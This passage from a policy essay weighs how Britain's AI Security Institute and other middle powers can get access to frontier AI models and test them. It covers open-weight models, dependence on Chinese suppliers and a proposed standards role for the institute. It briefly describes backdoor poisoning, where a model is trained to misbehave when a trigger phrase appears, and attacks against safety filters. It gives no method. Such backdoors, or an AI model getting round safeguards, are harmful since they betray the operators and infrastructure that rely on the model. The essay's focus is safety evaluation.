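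Some researchers want countries to share these costs. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes joint training and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of the 87 may already work for American companies, and persuading them to leave would be expensive. A deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha is a smaller example of countries combining their efforts (Goldman, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, 2026).

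Others consider the race a waste of money. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that countries build good models below the frontier and buy the best ones through several import deals. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) argues that the right choice depends partly on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country loses little by relying on the alternatives. If it is large and growing, a national model won't keep up, and the country needs something the United States wants in return for access.

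Leicht's approach looks like the better choice for defenders, because most of their work doesn't require the best model. An adequate national model also lets them refuse bad terms from an American company and still have something to use. Safety bodies gain much less. Korean officials would learn how to test by thoroughly testing a Korean model, but they still wouldn't know whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

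### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a safety body can have full access to the weights without asking the developer, and other researchers can repeat its experiments. American developers rarely give such access to their best models.

AISI has used this freedom to study safeguards. In October 2026 it examined open protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data to make them safer. The method worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. Testing whether it does requires changing the weights, so an ordinary customer account would not have been enough.

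Results from open models don't always carry over to closed ones. For example, no open model contains Fable's filters. Researchers can build imitations, but an attack that beats an imitation may fail against the real filters.

Open models also trail closed frontier models, though by less than they used to. In 2026 AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it also trailed the leading American models.

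AI models can improve a lot in a few months. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than three months earlier, couldn't do. A government that studied only open models might have learned that such attacks were possible four months or more after American officials did, when anyone could already download a model able to carry them out.

The strongest open models mostly come from China, so relying on them creates another dependence. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. ORF Middle East (2026) argues that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business uses, and advises governments to make sure they can switch suppliers. Beijing can't take back a model people have downloaded, but Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, by choice or on government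 orders, and the existing copies would then fall further behind each month.

There is also a security risk, because someone who controls a model's training can train it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. AISI's research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that such attacks may be easier than experts had believed. This is a good reason to keep an untrusted model away from a power grid's controls, but it matters less in a laboratory, where researchers can run the model without an internet connection.

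### A different job for AISI

After the autumn's interruption, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should build strengths that don't depend on seeing models early. One proposal is to make it the centre of Britain's private testing industry. AISI could develop its free toolkit, Inspect, into the standard that companies use, and help decide what evaluators must be able to do before they check AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those that qualify. This would take AISI beyond security research, so ministers would have to widen its remit.

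They also want AISI to lead research on neglected problems, such as how to verify claims about AI systems and how to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible. They think it could act as an impartial mediator on technical questions because it belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese government. AISI has already made some progress towards this role. On 12 October 2026, the day ministers confirmed that its early access would continue, it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

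Much of this work would continue after another request from the White House. Some of it could also make access easier to get. If researchers found a reliable way to check a developer's claims without handling its model, the developer would have less reason to fear a leak.

The obvious objection is that AISI would give up early warning. Writing a standard for evaluators wouldn't let it warn the National Cyber Security Centre that a model due out in two weeks can break into a hardened network. Regular access also gives AISI practice with the newest models and helps it recruit people who could earn more elsewhere. If it moved its best testers to other work, developers would have less reason to share their models, and Britain might lose the access it had just regained through diplomacy.

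Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI place less emphasis on early testing but continue it, so the objection applies mainly to how far AISI reduces that emphasis. They accept that AISI's technical staff are its most critical asset and that it must not overstretch them. With about 200 people, AISI could keep a team ready for pre-release tests while others worked on standards and research. That team would still need frontier models to practise on, but could use those already on sale between launches.
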